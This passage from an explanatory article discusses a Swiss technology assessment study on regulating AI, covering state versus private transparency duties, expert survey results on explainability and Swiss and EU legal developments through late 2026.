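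In the tax example, the canton might hold the electrician's data lawfully, store them securely and use them only for taxes, and still audit her district far more often than others. Data protection law would hardly cover this. The experts' main concerns about AI in general were biased data, a lack of accountability and the black box problem. Better control over personal data would not fully solve any of them.

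The draft rule on automated decisions had the same weakness. Under it, people would have learned that a machine had decided their case but not which data the machine had used. The study also expected the fully automated decisions covered by the rule to be fairly rare in practice.

### Stricter duties for the state

Christen and colleagues want stricter duties for the state than for private users of AI. An authority has to justify its decisions to the people affected. Private users would owe transparency on request, which means giving outsiders, such as civil society bodies, the information they need to detect harmful developments. This spares companies from publishing unread reports, but it depends on someone already suspecting a problem. A single rejected loan applicant rarely has enough evidence to suspect one, but an organisation that collects hundreds of complaints might.

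The expert survey supports this division only in part. As expected, 90% of respondents thought that legislators were mainly responsible for measures in public administration, far more than in any other field. But when the experts judged how well users should understand particular systems, their answers depended more on the stakes than on the type of user.

| Use of AI | Provider should be able to explain each decision | People affected should know that AI is involved |
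|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether offenders will reoffend | 85% | 92% |
| Assessing employees' health | 82% | 96% |
| Assessing bank customers' creditworthiness | 66% | 85% |
| Searching for tax evaders | 62% | 63% |

Going by these answers, employers and banks would face demands at least as strict as those on the tax office. The state's special position is a good reason to hold it to high standards, but it does little to justify expecting much less of a private employer whose software judges people's health.

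Other general advice applies to both public and private users. TA-SWISS recommends labelling AI clearly and simply, so that people know when they are dealing with a machine. It favours quality seals over a general requirement for market approval. Seals would be cheaper for developers, but buyers would have to decide how much to trust them. People who develop or use AI should also know something about ethics and law and be able to work with people from other disciplines.

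### Swiss and EU law since 2020

Since September 2023, Article 21 of the revised Data Protection Act has required federal bodies to label automated decisions. It still covers only decisions based exclusively on automated processing, so the study's criticism of the draft also applies to the Act.

On 12 February 2025, the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, received the *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025) from the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM, or BAKOM in German). It decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which mainly covers state actors. It also decided to change Swiss law sector by sector where possible, with rules for all sectors limited to central matters that affect fundamental rights. Switzerland signed the convention on 27 March 2025, according to *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* from the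 Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH).

This is close to what Christen and colleagues had recommended, but they may not have influenced the decision. Some of their recommendations drew on a report by a federal working group on AI, so the government may have followed its own earlier thinking. Swiss law was also already largely technology-neutral. The business federation economiesuisse, whose members would have to comply with a stricter law, welcomed the decision and argued that existing laws could deal with many of the questions.

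By late 2026, no bill had yet reached parliament. Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026) reported on 28 October that the government planned to open the public consultation on binding rules in spring 2027 and to supplement those rules with guidelines, industry standards and voluntary commitments. The government also published a survey of measures in each sector, which resembles the field-by-field review the study had proposed. According to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026), the survey is meant to show where authorities use AI and where there are risks.

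Schurter (2026) reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* that the plan faced criticism from National Council members in every parliamentary group, who were calling for stricter regulation and more attention to global AI risks. Experience with the EU's model cannot yet settle the argument, because the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*National Law Review*, July 2026).

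Netzwoche's *Wie KI die Bundesverwaltung effizienter machen soll* (2026) describes government plans to use more AI in the Swiss administration to automate back-office work, consultations between federal offices and reviews of individual cases. The Bundeskanzlei's *Strategie Einsatz von KI-Systemen in der Bundesverwaltung* already covers every AI system in the administration, whatever its purpose or technology, but a strategy does not give citizens rights they can enforce in court. Until new rules take effect, someone who objects to a partly automated case review must rely mainly on the constitution and existing procedural law, and may not know that AI was involved.
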